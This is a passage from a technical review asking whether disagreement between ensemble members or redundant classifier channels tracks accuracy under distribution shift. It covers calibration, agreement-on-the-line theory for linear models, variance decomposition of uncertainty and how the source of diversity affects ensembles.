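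| What differs between two runs | Test error | Disagreement | Largest gap that calibration allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and starting parameters | 33.6% | 34.8% | 4.4 points |
| Data only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 4.9 points |
| Starting parameters only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 9.8 points |
| Order of the data only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 10.1 points |

If disagreement equalled error both before and after a shift, the agreement line and the accuracy line would coincide. The channels would also share many of their failures. With two classes, D = e₁ + e₂ − 2J, where D is the disagreement rate, e₁ and e₂ are the channels' error rates, and J is the rate at which both are wrong. If D equals each channel's error rate, J is half that rate, so when one channel is wrong, the other is also wrong half of the time.

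Jiang and colleagues trace the equality to calibration. Training the same network very many times with different seeds produces an ensemble, and for each input, some share of the runs chooses each class. The ensemble is class-wise calibrated if these shares match the true frequencies, so that, for example, 80% of the patches that 80% of runs label as tumour do contain one. The proof for two classes takes four steps.

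1. Take all the patches that a share q of the runs label as tumour.
2. Two runs picked at random disagree on such a patch if one labels it tumour and the other does not. The probability is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
3. Because of calibration, a share q of these patches really contain a tumour, and on those a random run is wrong with probability 1 − q. The other patches, a share 1 − q, contain none, and there a random run is wrong with probability q. The error rate is therefore also 2q(1 − q).
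4. The two rates match for every q, so they match over the whole dataset.

In a calibrated ensemble, the true label behaves like the prediction of one more network, so a network differs from the truth as often as it differs from another network. For example, on inputs where 80% of the networks choose one class and 20% choose the other, both rates are 32%.

The proof works for any kind of model and any test data, including shifted data, as long as the ensemble is calibrated on those data. If it isn't, the gap between disagreement and error is at most the calibration error, listed in the last column of the table. The measured gaps were only 1 to 3 points. Jiang and colleagues also tested networks on PACS, the collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. When the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly equaled error for all but three combinations of training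 style and test style: photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs.

### Calibration fails when the data change

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, reproduced this work and found that the proof explains less than it seems to. The average disagreement between members equals the error rate that the ensemble's own probabilities imply. Calibration, in the form that the proof requires, makes this implied error equal the true error almost by definition. This leaves open why ensembles should be calibrated, which Jiang and colleagues do not try to answer.

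There is also a practical problem, because checking calibration on new data requires labels, and anyone who has labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of the criticism.

Kirsch and Gal tested whether calibration carries over from old data to new. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. They started with the images on which the networks disagreed least and gradually added those with more disagreement. Calibration became worse as disagreement rose, even on CIFAR-10, and it was markedly worse on CINIC-10. The guarantee is therefore weakest on the inputs where an alarm based on disagreement should fire.

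Calibration cannot explain all of their results, though. While calibration kept getting worse, the gap between disagreement and error levelled off, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. Nor can calibration explain the results in the previous section, where the agreement line often matched the accuracy line even though using agreement as a direct estimate of accuracy was wrong by 5 to 9 points. The linear relationship can evidently hold even when agreement does not equal accuracy.

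### Agreement without accuracy

Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, tried to derive the equality from what networks learn, without assuming calibration. They trained 20 networks on different subsets of CIFAR-10, extracted the main patterns in each network's last layer, and matched them across networks, which gave 680 distinct features. A few features occur in many images, while many others occur in only a few. The more common a feature is, the more networks learn it. Pairs of networks that share many features make many of the same mistakes.

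One mathematical model has two kinds of input, some with a few common features and others with many rare ones. A network classifies an input correctly if it has learned at least one of the input's features, and otherwise it guesses. Two guessing networks tend to guess alike if they share features. In simulations, agreement tracks accuracy over a wide range of settings, but the two diverge when the number of rare features changes relative to the number of common ones.

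This led to a prediction that Jiang, Baek and Kolter tested. Merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two, three or five should not change the gap between agreement and accuracy, and the gap stayed at 4 to 5 points. Sorting the images by how blue they are and treating each fifth as a separate dataset should change the gap, and it grew to between 7 and 10 points in three of the five groups but stayed at 5 in the other two. So the equality can fail even when training and test data come from the same source.

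More recent theory shows that agreement doesn't need accuracy at all. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, study models that output numbers, and measure disagreement as the average squared difference between two models' outputs. Their argument rests on an identity:

**disagreement = 2 × (error of model 1 + error of model 2 − 2 × error of their average)**

where each error is a mean squared error. Two models thus disagree only to the extent that averaging them would help. The average of two networks of a given size is itself a network of twice that size. Suppose each network is already close to the best possible for its size, and doubling the size would barely reduce the error. Then averaging can't help much either, and the two networks must nearly agree, however wrong they both are.

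Eaton and colleagues want models to agree, because conflicting predictions make decisions look arbitrary. Their result is a warning for redundant channels, because different seeds and different samples of the same data produce disagreement only while the networks still have room to improve. The proof covers only data from the training distribution, so disagreement could return after a shift, but the proof gives no reason to expect it to be proportional to error.

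### Strong networks are right where weak ones are

One explanation for the accuracy line works directly with shifted data. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, measured how often a weaker network is right on an image that a stronger one gets wrong. For a designer, this is how often the weaker channel could correct the stronger one. Among 66 ImageNet models with widely varying accuracies, it happened on fewer than 9% of images for every pair, and on fewer than 5% for about three quarters of the pairs.

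To see how such overlap produces a line, suppose it is complete, so that a stronger network is right on every image a weaker one gets right. Three networks with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% then divide the images into four bands. All three are right on 60% of images, only the better two on another 10%, only the best on another 10%, and none on the remaining 20%. A shift changes the size of each band. If the two middle bands both grow from 10% to 12%, the accuracies still rise in equal steps, so the three points lie on a straight line. Changes in the first and last bands move all three points up or down by the same amount.

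The overlap alone isn't enough, because a shift could enlarge one middle band and empty the other. If the bands became 40% and 0%, the accuracies could be 50%, 90% and 90%, which is far from a line. Mania and Sra therefore also require that the shift change the size of all such bands by similar factors. Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, 95% of the combinations they measured occurred at 1 to 1.25 times their original frequency, give or take half a percentage point.

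They also calculated that, for shifts no larger than the one to ImageNetV2, the middle of three networks with these accuracies can miss the line by at most 5.5 points if the networks are fully ordered, but by up to 16 if they err independently. The accuracy line is so straight partly because networks fail on the same images, which makes one channel less likely to cover for another.

But this account does not explain the agreement line. With two classes, two networks that were right on exactly the same inputs would agree on everything, before and after the shift, whatever their accuracy. For agreement to fall as accuracy falls, the networks' errors need some independence as well as some overlap.

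It is also unclear why networks overlap so much. Mania and Sra ask whether the cause is the training data, the type of model or something else. They guess that CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, lies off the line on ImageNetV2 because it resembles the other models less.

### The same slope but different intercepts

Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) were the first to prove a result about the two lines together, in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*. They studied random features regression, a simplified two-layer network whose first layer is random and only the second is trained. The inputs follow a normal distribution, and the shift changes how much they vary in each direction. The outputs are numbers, so disagreement is again an average squared difference.

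The result depends on whether the two networks share their random first layer, but not on whether they learn from the same examples. If their first layers differ, each network has more features than training examples, and training uses no regularisation (a penalty on large weights), then OOD disagreement is an exact linear function of ID disagreement across networks of different widths. This line has the same slope as the line for error, but its intercept can differ.

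The error and disagreement lines have the same slope because making the network wider changes only one term, which appears in both formulas, and the shift multiplies that term by the same factor in each. That factor is the slope. The terms that don't depend on width set the intercepts, and for error they include label noise, which disagreement between networks cannot measure. Someone who used the disagreement line in place of the error line would correctly predict the difference between two networks' errors but misjudge the errors themselves.

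With regularisation, the line is only approximate. There is no line if the network has fewer features than examples, or if the two networks share their first layer and differ only in their training data. The last case resembles two channels built on one frozen foundation model and fine-tuned on different examples, although a random first layer is a crude substitute for a pretrained one.

Lee and colleagues also tested the model on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, corrupted ImageNet images and Camelyon17. Disagreement followed a straight line on all three, but error did not, particularly on the last two. They attribute this to concept shift, which disagreement does not measure. Whatever the cause, a user who checked for a straight agreement line before trusting the estimates would have wrongly trusted them here.

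### Agreement between two linear classifiers

*Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) gives the most complete explanation so far, and the first in which both slope and intercept match. The setting is again very simple, with two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1. Within each class, the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance σ²Σ, where Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together, and σ sets the overall scale. A classifier is a list of weights, w. It computes a weighted sum of the features, called its score, and chooses a class by the score's sign.

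Within a class, the score also follows a normal distribution. A classifier's accuracy therefore depends only on how many standard deviations separate the average score from zero:

**accuracy = Φ(z)**, where z = wᵀμ / (σ√(wᵀΣw))

So z is simply the accuracy on the probit scale. For two classifiers, one more number matters, the correlation between their scores among inputs of the same class:

**ρ = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)**

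Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter call ρ the similarity score. Two classifiers with ρ = 1 have the same score up to a scale factor and give identical answers. If ρ = 0, their errors are independent. Write B(a, b; ρ) for the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ fall below a and b. Then

**agreement = B(z₁, z₂; ρ) + B(−z₁, −z₂; ρ)**

The first term is the probability that both classifiers are right, and the second, the joint failure rate, is the probability that both are wrong.

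Suppose the shift only changes scale, moving the class averages closer together or spreading each class more widely. Multiplying the averages by α and the spread by γ multiplies every classifier's z by m = α/γ, so accuracy follows an exact line with slope m, as Miller and colleagues had shown. The similarity score doesn't change, because Σ doesn't. Agreement changes from B(z₁, z₂; ρ) + B(−z₁, −z₂; ρ) to the same expression with mz₁ and mz₂, and the new value is not guaranteed to lie on the accuracy line.

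Agreement need not follow accuracy, as an example with invented figures shows. Take two classifiers that are each 95% accurate, with ρ = 0. Because their errors are independent, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of inputs and disagree on 9.5%. A shift with m = 0.5 halves z from 1.645 to 0.822, which lowers accuracy to 79.5%. They now agree on 0.795² + 0.205² = 67.4% of inputs, so disagreement has risen to about 32.6%. If agreement followed the accuracy line, disagreement would be only 25.6%, because agreement of 90.5% is 1.311 on the probit scale, and half of that, 0.655, converts back to 74.4% agreement.

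The same calculation with ρ = 0.4 gives a rise in disagreement from 8.1% to 25.2%. The line's prediction is 24.2%, only one percentage point lower.

The classifiers with ρ = 0 are the ideal redundant pair. Their errors are independent both before and after the shift, so they fail together on 4.2% of inputs, no more often than expected by chance. Yet they are seven points off the line, so in this case leaving the line is a sign that diversity has persisted.

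When agreement doesn't follow the same line as accuracy, estimates of accuracy are still biased, in a direction that depends on ρ. Using the slope from pairs with ρ = 0 gives an estimated accuracy after the shift of about 71% instead of 79.5%. Using the slope from pairs with ρ = 0.9 gives about 88%, so networks that are too alike make the system look more accurate than it is.

The theory also helps explain why the error correlation of the invented tissue classifiers from the start rose from 0.16 to 0.25. Two linear classifiers with ρ = 0.42 and the same error rates would disagree almost exactly as often as those did, on 8% of inputs before the shift and 24.3% after it, and their error correlation would rise from 0.16 to 0.24. A change of scale alone therefore produces nearly all of the rise that looked like a loss of independence, without changing how similar the classifiers are.

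### How similar the classifiers have to be

For which values of ρ does the line hold? There is no simple formula for agreement on the probit scale, so Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter searched numerically. They counted the line as holding if agreement missed it by at most 0.05 on the probit scale, which is never more than two percentage points. They then fitted a formula to the results:

**ρ = 0.3 z₁z₂(√m − 0.2) ± δ**, where δ = 0.1m − 0.1m²(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂) + 0.5m³

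The table applies it to two classifiers with 95% accuracy. The limits are approximate, because the formula is a fit by hand.

| m | Accuracy after the shift | Values of ρ for which the line holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90.6% | 0.25 to 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 79.5% | 0.31 to 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 62.9% | 0.18 to 0.22 |

Under a mild shift, the range includes almost any ordinary pair. It becomes very narrow under a severe shift, where the pair with ρ = 0 lies outside it in every row.

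The two extremes of m explain why the range narrows. At m = 1 nothing has changed, so every pair is on the line whatever its ρ. As m approaches 0, the difference between the classes disappears in the noise and each classifier's accuracy falls towards 50%. Agreement would also have to fall to 50% to stay on the line, but two classifiers with correlated scores still respond to the noise in similar ways, so their agreement levels off at ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, or 63% for ρ = 0.4. Only independent classifiers would reach 50%, so the permitted similarity moves towards zero as the shift grows. The range also narrows because the line's prediction by then hardly depends on ρ, while actual agreement depends on it strongly.

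Real networks sometimes fall inside such a range, and the theory offers an explanation for classifiers that are a mixture of the best possible classifier and a random direction. This mixture imitates training that starts from random weights and stops at different points. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so two such classifiers resemble each other only through the part of the best classifier that both have learned. If all features vary equally, their similarity score is close to z₁z₂/z*², where z₁ and z₂ are the two classifiers' accuracies on the probit scale and z* is the best classifier's.

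This grows with z₁z₂, as does the middle of the permitted range, so a collection of classifiers can stay on the line together. The two quantities match best if the task is nearly solvable. For m = 0.5, the best classifier should have an ID accuracy of about 99.5%. If it were much weaker, two 95% classifiers would have to be close copies of it, and therefore too similar to each other.

On this account, the line appears because ordinarily trained networks share mostly correct knowledge and otherwise differ at random. Engineered diversity changes the balance between the two. Channels that learned the same shortcut share that shortcut as well as correct knowledge and have a higher ρ, while channels trained to disagree may have a lower ρ.

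### A test on CLIP features

Similarity scores (ρ) cluster tightly only if the data vary in many directions. If a few directions dominate, the random parts of two classifiers no longer cancel out, and ρ differs widely from pair to pair. Agreement should then scatter around the line even where accuracy doesn't.

To test this, Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter trained linear classifiers on features a version of CLIP extracts from CIFAR-10 images, and evaluated them on the 19 kinds of damage in CIFAR-10C. For most kinds, both linear correlations were strong. The table shows the R² values for the six kinds with the largest differences and, for comparison, fog.

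| Damage | R² of the accuracy line | R² of the agreement line |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Shot noise | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Speckle noise | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Glass blur | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Impulse noise | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| JPEG compression | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Fog | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Features varied in fewer directions under the failing kinds of shift than under the others, and the largest shifts had the weakest agreement lines. Both findings fit the theory. But they come from one pretrained model, and four of the six failures are types of noise, so this is closer to one or two independent confirmations than to six.

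In these failures, accuracy is still predictable but the agreement plot is scattered. A user who checks that plot first would reject estimates that might have been usable, but this is much less dangerous than trusting a bad estimate.

### When accuracy leaves the line

The dangerous case is the reverse, in which agreement follows a clean line and accuracy does not. Most real shifts change more than scale, and accuracy then deviates from its line. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter split the resulting deviation of agreement into three parts:

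- the deviation that a pure change of scale would already cause, as in the pair with ρ = 0;
- the deviation that agreement inherits because the two accuracies are off their line;
- the deviation that arises because the shift changes Σ, and with it the similarity score, from ρ to a new value ρ′.

Their theorem concerns the inherited part. Take the classifier whose accuracy falls furthest from the line, assume it falls below, and pair it with the best possible classifier. Agreement with a near-perfect classifier is nearly the same thing as accuracy, so most of the deviation must show up in agreement as well. In symbols,

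**largest inherited deviation of agreement ≥ [Φ(ms) − Φ(−ms)] × largest deviation of accuracy**, where s = √(z*² − z²)

Here z is the deviating classifier's ID accuracy on the probit scale, and z* is the best classifier's. If the best classifier is 99% accurate and the deviating one is 70% accurate, agreement inherits at least 93% of the deviation under a mild shift (m = 0.8) and at least 35% under a severe one (m = 0.2).

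Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter conclude that agreement cannot stay on the line when accuracy does not. The theorem shows less than that, because it bounds only one of three parts, and the other two could cancel that part. It also requires a near-perfect classifier in the collection, which is hard to confirm without labels. It cannot cover pure concept shift, which leaves agreement unchanged whatever happens to accuracy.

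### Which features does the shift amplify?

The third part of the deviation matters most for engineered diversity, because ρ measures how much of the difference between two channels affects their answers on a given set of data. A small example shows how far a shift can move ρ. Suppose there are three independent features and two classifiers, with weights (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Both classifiers use feature 1, and each also uses one feature the other doesn't. The similarity score is then feature 1's variance as a fraction of the total variance in each classifier's score. If all three features have a variance of 1, it is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

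If the weights stay fixed and a shift multiplies the variance of the shared feature by nine, the similarity score becomes 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. If the shift instead multiplies the variance of each of the two private features by nine, the score becomes 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1.

The two shifts reduce accuracy equally. Each raises the variance of both classifiers' scores from 2 to 10, so if both classifiers were 95% accurate and the class averages don't change, both fall to 76.9%. The table shows the pair under each shift, and under a pure change of scale that lowers accuracy by the same amount.

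| | ρ | Error rate of each | Disagreement | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 0.5 | 5% | 7.6% | 1.2% |
| All variances × 5 | 0.5 | 23.1% | 24.7% | 10.7% |
| Shared feature's variance × 9 | 0.9 | 23.1% | 10.9% | 17.6% |
| Private features' variances × 9 | 0.1 | 23.1% | 33.6% | 6.3% |

Noise in the private features makes the classifiers almost independent and more than quadruples their disagreement. Noise in the shared feature raises disagreement by only three points but error by eighteen. The classifiers are then wrong together on more than one input in six, and comparing their answers doesn't reveal any of those failures.

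Real networks are not linear, and their features are rarely independent. But the example shows why tests on ID data can't settle whether built-in difference will last, since accuracy, disagreement and similarity before the shift are the same in all three cases. To predict which case will occur, a designer would have to know which features the channels share and whether the new conditions will disturb the shared features or the private ones. For instance, if two pedestrian detectors both rely on contrast and only one of them also uses colour, glare that ruins the contrast could make them fail together, however differently they behaved in clear weather.

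## Does disagreement grow by more than the members' own uncertainty explains?

Glare can make two pedestrian detectors disagree, and it can also lower each detector's confidence in its own answer. If the drop in confidence fully explains the extra disagreement, one detector's confidence would give almost the same warning, and comparing two would add little. Researchers long expected an ensemble's disagreement to provide more information than one member's confidence does.

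### Why members were expected to diverge

All members fit the same training data, so they must give similar answers near those data. Nothing forces them to agree farther away, so their disagreement should grow there.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. The ensemble's average prediction was much less certain on the letters, and adding members made it less certain still. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, and disagreed more on letters that look unlike the digits.

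Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) explained in *Deep Ensembles* why different random seeds are enough to produce this diversity. Networks that start from different random parameters learn quite different functions, while checkpoints from one training run give similar predictions. On the artificially damaged images of CIFAR-10C, independently trained networks diverged more than variants built around a single network, and the gap widened under the shift. When CIFAR-10 networks were tested on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, the average divergence was 0.384 between independent runs and 0.153 between checkpoints of one run.

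They saw this as the reason ensembles did better than other methods under dataset shift in an earlier large comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019). But an ensemble can become less certain either because its members differ more or because each member has become less certain by itself.

### Splitting the ensemble's uncertainty in two

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, separated the two. A classifier gives each class a probability, and they measure its uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. This is the chance that two labels drawn at random from those probabilities would differ. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' probabilities, and its uncertainty splits exactly:

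**ensemble uncertainty = variance between members + average uncertainty of the members**

The variance is the average squared distance of the members' probabilities from their mean, added up over the classes.

Suppose one member outputs (0.9, 0.1) for two classes and another outputs (0.7, 0.3). Their uncertainties are 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18 and 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42, which average 0.30. The ensemble outputs (0.8, 0.2), whose uncertainty is 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32. The 0.02 difference between the ensemble's uncertainty and the members' average is the variance, because each probability lies 0.1 from its mean, and 0.1² summed over the two classes is 0.02.

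The table adds two other pairs.

| Members' outputs | Ensemble uncertainty | Variance | Members' average uncertainty | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.30 | Yes |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 | No |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 | No |

Pairs with the same variance can have different disagreement rates. The first two pairs have equal variance, but only the second pair gives different answers. With two classes, the ensemble's uncertainty cannot exceed 0.5, so when members are very unsure, their variance must be small. The second pair already has the largest variance its members' uncertainty allows. Only members that are confident in opposite answers, like the third pair, can have a large variance.

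### Comparing inputs on which the members are equally unsure

Abe and colleagues trained ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, each five times with different seeds. They tested the CIFAR-10 ensembles on CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10C and CINIC-10, and the ImageNet ensembles on ImageNetV2 and on damaged ImageNet images.

Variance was generally higher on OOD data, as earlier work had found. They then checked whether it was still higher once they took the members' own uncertainty into account:

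1. For each image, compute the members' average uncertainty and the variance between them.
2. Fit a smooth curve through the ID images that gives the expected variance at each level of average uncertainty.
3. Fit another curve through the OOD images.
4. Compare the areas under the two curves.

The ID and OOD curves were nearly identical. If members disagreed more away from the training data, the OOD curve should lie above the ID curve at every level of uncertainty. For two of the ensembles, one tested on CINIC-10 and the other on ImageNetV2, the areas under the curves differed by about 1%. Abe and colleagues also shuffled the ID and OOD images together 100 times and recomputed the difference. In many cases, the real difference was no larger than chance could produce. An entropy-based measure of diversity gave similar results.

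On this account, variance rises because OOD data contain more images on which each member is unsure, and these shifted images are much like ordinary hard ones. Suppose variance is 0.01 on easy images and 0.10 on hard ones, and a shift raises the share of hard images from 10% to 40%. Average variance then rises from 0.019 to 0.046, although the variance on each kind of image is unchanged.

This result does not follow from the arithmetic of the decomposition. On a two-class problem, two members with an average uncertainty of 0.30 can have a variance anywhere from 0 to 0.20. Other kinds of model behave differently. Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty they could calculate exactly, to 25 points between 0 and 5. The model's equivalent of variance was much higher between −5 and 0, where it had no data, even at equal levels of noise.

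Some results on damaged images were exceptions. For one architecture, DenseNet-169, the variance at a given level of uncertainty rose noticeably under the strongest Gaussian noise. Abe and colleagues give such exceptions less weight because they did not appear consistently across networks and types of damage. That is reasonable for a general conclusion, but less reassuring for a designer whose cameras produce that kind of noise.

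The linear classifiers in the previous section suggest how an exception might arise. At a given level of uncertainty, noise in the features that only one classifier uses would raise variance, and noise in the shared feature would lower it. The matching curves suggest that the natural shifts had little of either effect, at least on average.

In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) found much the same under a larger shift, using images from classes absent from training. They trained five networks on 200 ImageNet classes. At a given level of average uncertainty, the networks disagreed about as much on unknown classes as on known ones, though slightly more on images of textures. Disagreement was more useful for detecting unknown classes in a set of images chosen because a network was confidently wrong about them. Xia and Bouganis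 suggest that each network is confident on such images, which leaves room for the networks to differ.

### Variance as a measure of what a larger network would change

Variance equals the gain from averaging, which may help explain what it measures if it does not measure distance from the training data. Eaton and colleagues used this identity for numerical outputs. For class probabilities, the error is the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, coded as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. If the first class is correct in the example above, the members score 0.02 and 0.18, an average of 0.10, while the ensemble scores 0.08, a gain of 0.02.

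Abe and colleagues compared this gain with the gain from using a larger network. They chose an ensemble of four small networks and a single wide network with almost the same accuracy, about 94% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on CIFAR-10.1. They then measured how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on one small network for each image. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on ID data and 0.76 on OOD data, so the ensemble helped on largely the same images as the wide network.

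*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) proves a version of this for random features regression, the simplified network with a random first layer from the previous section. The proof assumes that each member has more features than training examples and is trained without regularisation. Under mild conditions on the features, the average of infinitely many such members is the same function as one infinitely wide network. The variance of the members' predictions at any input, shifted or not, is therefore the expected squared difference between a member's prediction and the wide network's.

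A small variance therefore means that more width would barely change the answer, not that the training data contained anything like the input. Dern and colleagues show that variance would match a standard Bayesian measure of uncertainty if the features were normally distributed, but that it does not for more realistic features.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that uncertainty based on disagreement collapses as networks grow, in architectures from simple networks to vision transformers. This is a problem for designers who use very large networks as channels. Kirsch suggests that a large network already behaves like an average of many smaller ones, and averages vary less than the things they average. If each channel behaved like an average of ten independent small networks, for example, the variance between channels would be a tenth of the variance between the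 small networks.

### Accuracy after averaging

Abe and colleagues tested whether diversity helps an ensemble lose less accuracy under distribution shift than a single network does. They added ensembles to the kind of accuracy plot that Miller and colleagues had made for single networks. Ensembles and single networks followed the same trend, both from CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 and from ImageNet to ImageNetV2. An ensemble was more accurate than its members on the new data, but only by about as much as its higher ID accuracy predicted.

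They repeated the test with mixed architectures. They grouped 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks by accuracy and drew four at random from each group, so the members had similar accuracy but often had different architectures. These ensembles followed the trend too, so mixing architectures gave no special protection against the shift. A single network with the same in-distribution accuracy as the ensemble would do about as well, although training one isn't always easy.

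This accuracy test included mixed architectures, but the comparison of variance at equal uncertainty used members that differed only by seed. That comparison therefore does not show whether more deliberate forms of diversity would make members disagree by more than their own uncertainty explains.

### What a comparison of answers can still reveal

Abe and colleagues studied systems that average the probabilities from image classifiers. A comparator in a car may simply check whether two channels give the same answer, which doesn't require either channel to report a probability, calibrated or otherwise. It would treat the first two pairs in the table above differently, even though their variances are equal.

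Accounting for a member's own uncertainty requires a confidence score that means the same thing before and after the shift. Channels from different manufacturers may report confidence on different scales or not at all, and a channel with a damaged camera could be confidently wrong. Disagreement with a second channel that has its own camera may then be the only sign of the error. The results are also averages over thousands of images, so one strong disagreement between confident channels can still be informative.

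The shifts were also fairly moderate. In Abe's experiments, the classes stayed the same, and no test set was designed to make a learned shortcut fail.

### Does disagreement carry separate information?

Many researchers treat variance between members as a measure of what the networks have not learned (epistemic uncertainty), and the members' average uncertainty as a measure of ambiguity in the input (aleatoric uncertainty). In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested twelve methods that produce both measures, including ensembles. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two was at least 0.78 for every method. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi et al. estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

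De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reply that correlation alone doesn't prove failure, since the two causes may occur together. They changed one cause at a time, either by training on less data or by giving some training examples random labels. For an ImageNet ensemble trained from scratch, disagreement had a correlation of about 0.97 with the accuracy lost from having less data, and close to zero with the accuracy lost from random labels.

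On CIFAR-10, ensembles trained on less data disagreed more, even though their members were individually less uncertain. The relationship between disagreement and uncertainty therefore depends on the particular networks. This is consistent with Abe and colleagues' results, because they kept the networks fixed and changed the inputs.

Pretraining weakened the separation. When De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks on CIFAR-10 from the same ImageNet weights, the networks disagreed very little, and each measure correlated above 0.9 with the cause it was supposed to ignore. Channels built from one foundation model may have the same problem, although this evidence comes from a single small ensemble.

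### Regression, segmentation and other tasks

The ceiling on variance applies only to probabilities, so ensemble members that predict a number, such as a temperature, could diverge much further. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) used ensembles of 100 networks to forecast El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific. It cites climate projections in which ensembles helped more as the climate moved further from the training data, and takes this as a sign that disagreement grows with the shift. The paper also reports that no single network of the same architecture matched the ensemble, but a larger network might, and that is the comparison that matters for Abe's argument.

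On tables of numerical data, *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) found that the part of uncertainty due to disagreement grew more under a shift for ordinary ensembles than for two substitutes that need less computation. But Abe and colleagues also found that variance grew, before they compared inputs with equal uncertainty.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that replace slow engineering simulations, warns that members with similar solutions differ little even when their shared prediction is wrong. Their disagreement has no ceiling, but that doesn't guarantee it will grow. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested networks that work on graphs, such as the links between users. A shift in the graph's structure cut accuracy sharply on two datasets, and five-member ensembles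 estimated uncertainty little better than a single network.

The best evidence for extra disagreement comes from medical segmentation, in which a network labels every point of a scan. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) tested three networks with different seeds on artificially degraded scans from 271 brain-tumour cases. Disagreement rose by about 31% under severe blur and 23% under severe bias (a distortion of the scan's brightness), while the confidence of a single network barely changed.

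If one network's confidence hardly changes while disagreement rises by almost a third, the members' own uncertainty seems unlikely to explain the whole rise. But this comparison is looser than Abe's because it uses average changes instead of comparing points with equal uncertainty. Percentages can also mislead when one quantity is much smaller than the other. For example, if average uncertainty rose from 0.30 to 0.306 and variance from 0.020 to 0.026, both would grow by 0.006, but the percentage increases would be 2% and 30%.

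*Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026), which combines different programs that outline the hippocampus in brain scans, gives a reason why results may vary between ensembles. A poor scan is harder for every program to outline, but it may also differ more from one program's training data than from another's. Disagreement can then rise because the shift affects the members unequally. This could happen with channels trained on scans from different hospitals, but not with members that differ only by seed, because they share their training data.

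## Does diversity from seeds, data, architecture and pretraining survive a shift?

In most of the ensembles in the previous section, the channels differed only by random seed. A designer can also give each channel its own share of the data, a different architecture or a different pretrained model to start from. These choices don't alter the training objective, which is still to make each channel as accurate as possible, so any disagreement is a by-product.

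Whether diversity survives a shift depends less on its source than on how much the networks still have in common when training ends. Networks trained from scratch share very little. The source matters a great deal for copies of one foundation model, which share almost everything.

### Networks trained from scratch

Saxena, Kim and colleagues, in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, trained three sets of ResNet18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 passes through the data. Runs in the first set differed only in their starting parameters, and runs in the second only in the order of the images. In the third, each run had its own random sample of the images. On test images with artificial snow, agreement followed the accuracy line in all three sets.

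This result comes from one network and one kind of damage, but it fits what Baek and colleagues found with hundreds of networks, including pairs with different architectures. For networks trained from scratch, the source of diversity affects where a pair starts on the line but doesn't change the line. Abe and colleagues found that mixing architectures doesn't protect accuracy either.

### Copies of one foundation model

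Training from scratch is expensive, so many designers briefly fine-tune a foundation model instead. Channels built this way may be very similar, like the three fine-tuned networks that De Jong and colleagues tested. Saxena and colleagues studied whether such channels can still disagree enough after a shift for their agreement to track accuracy.

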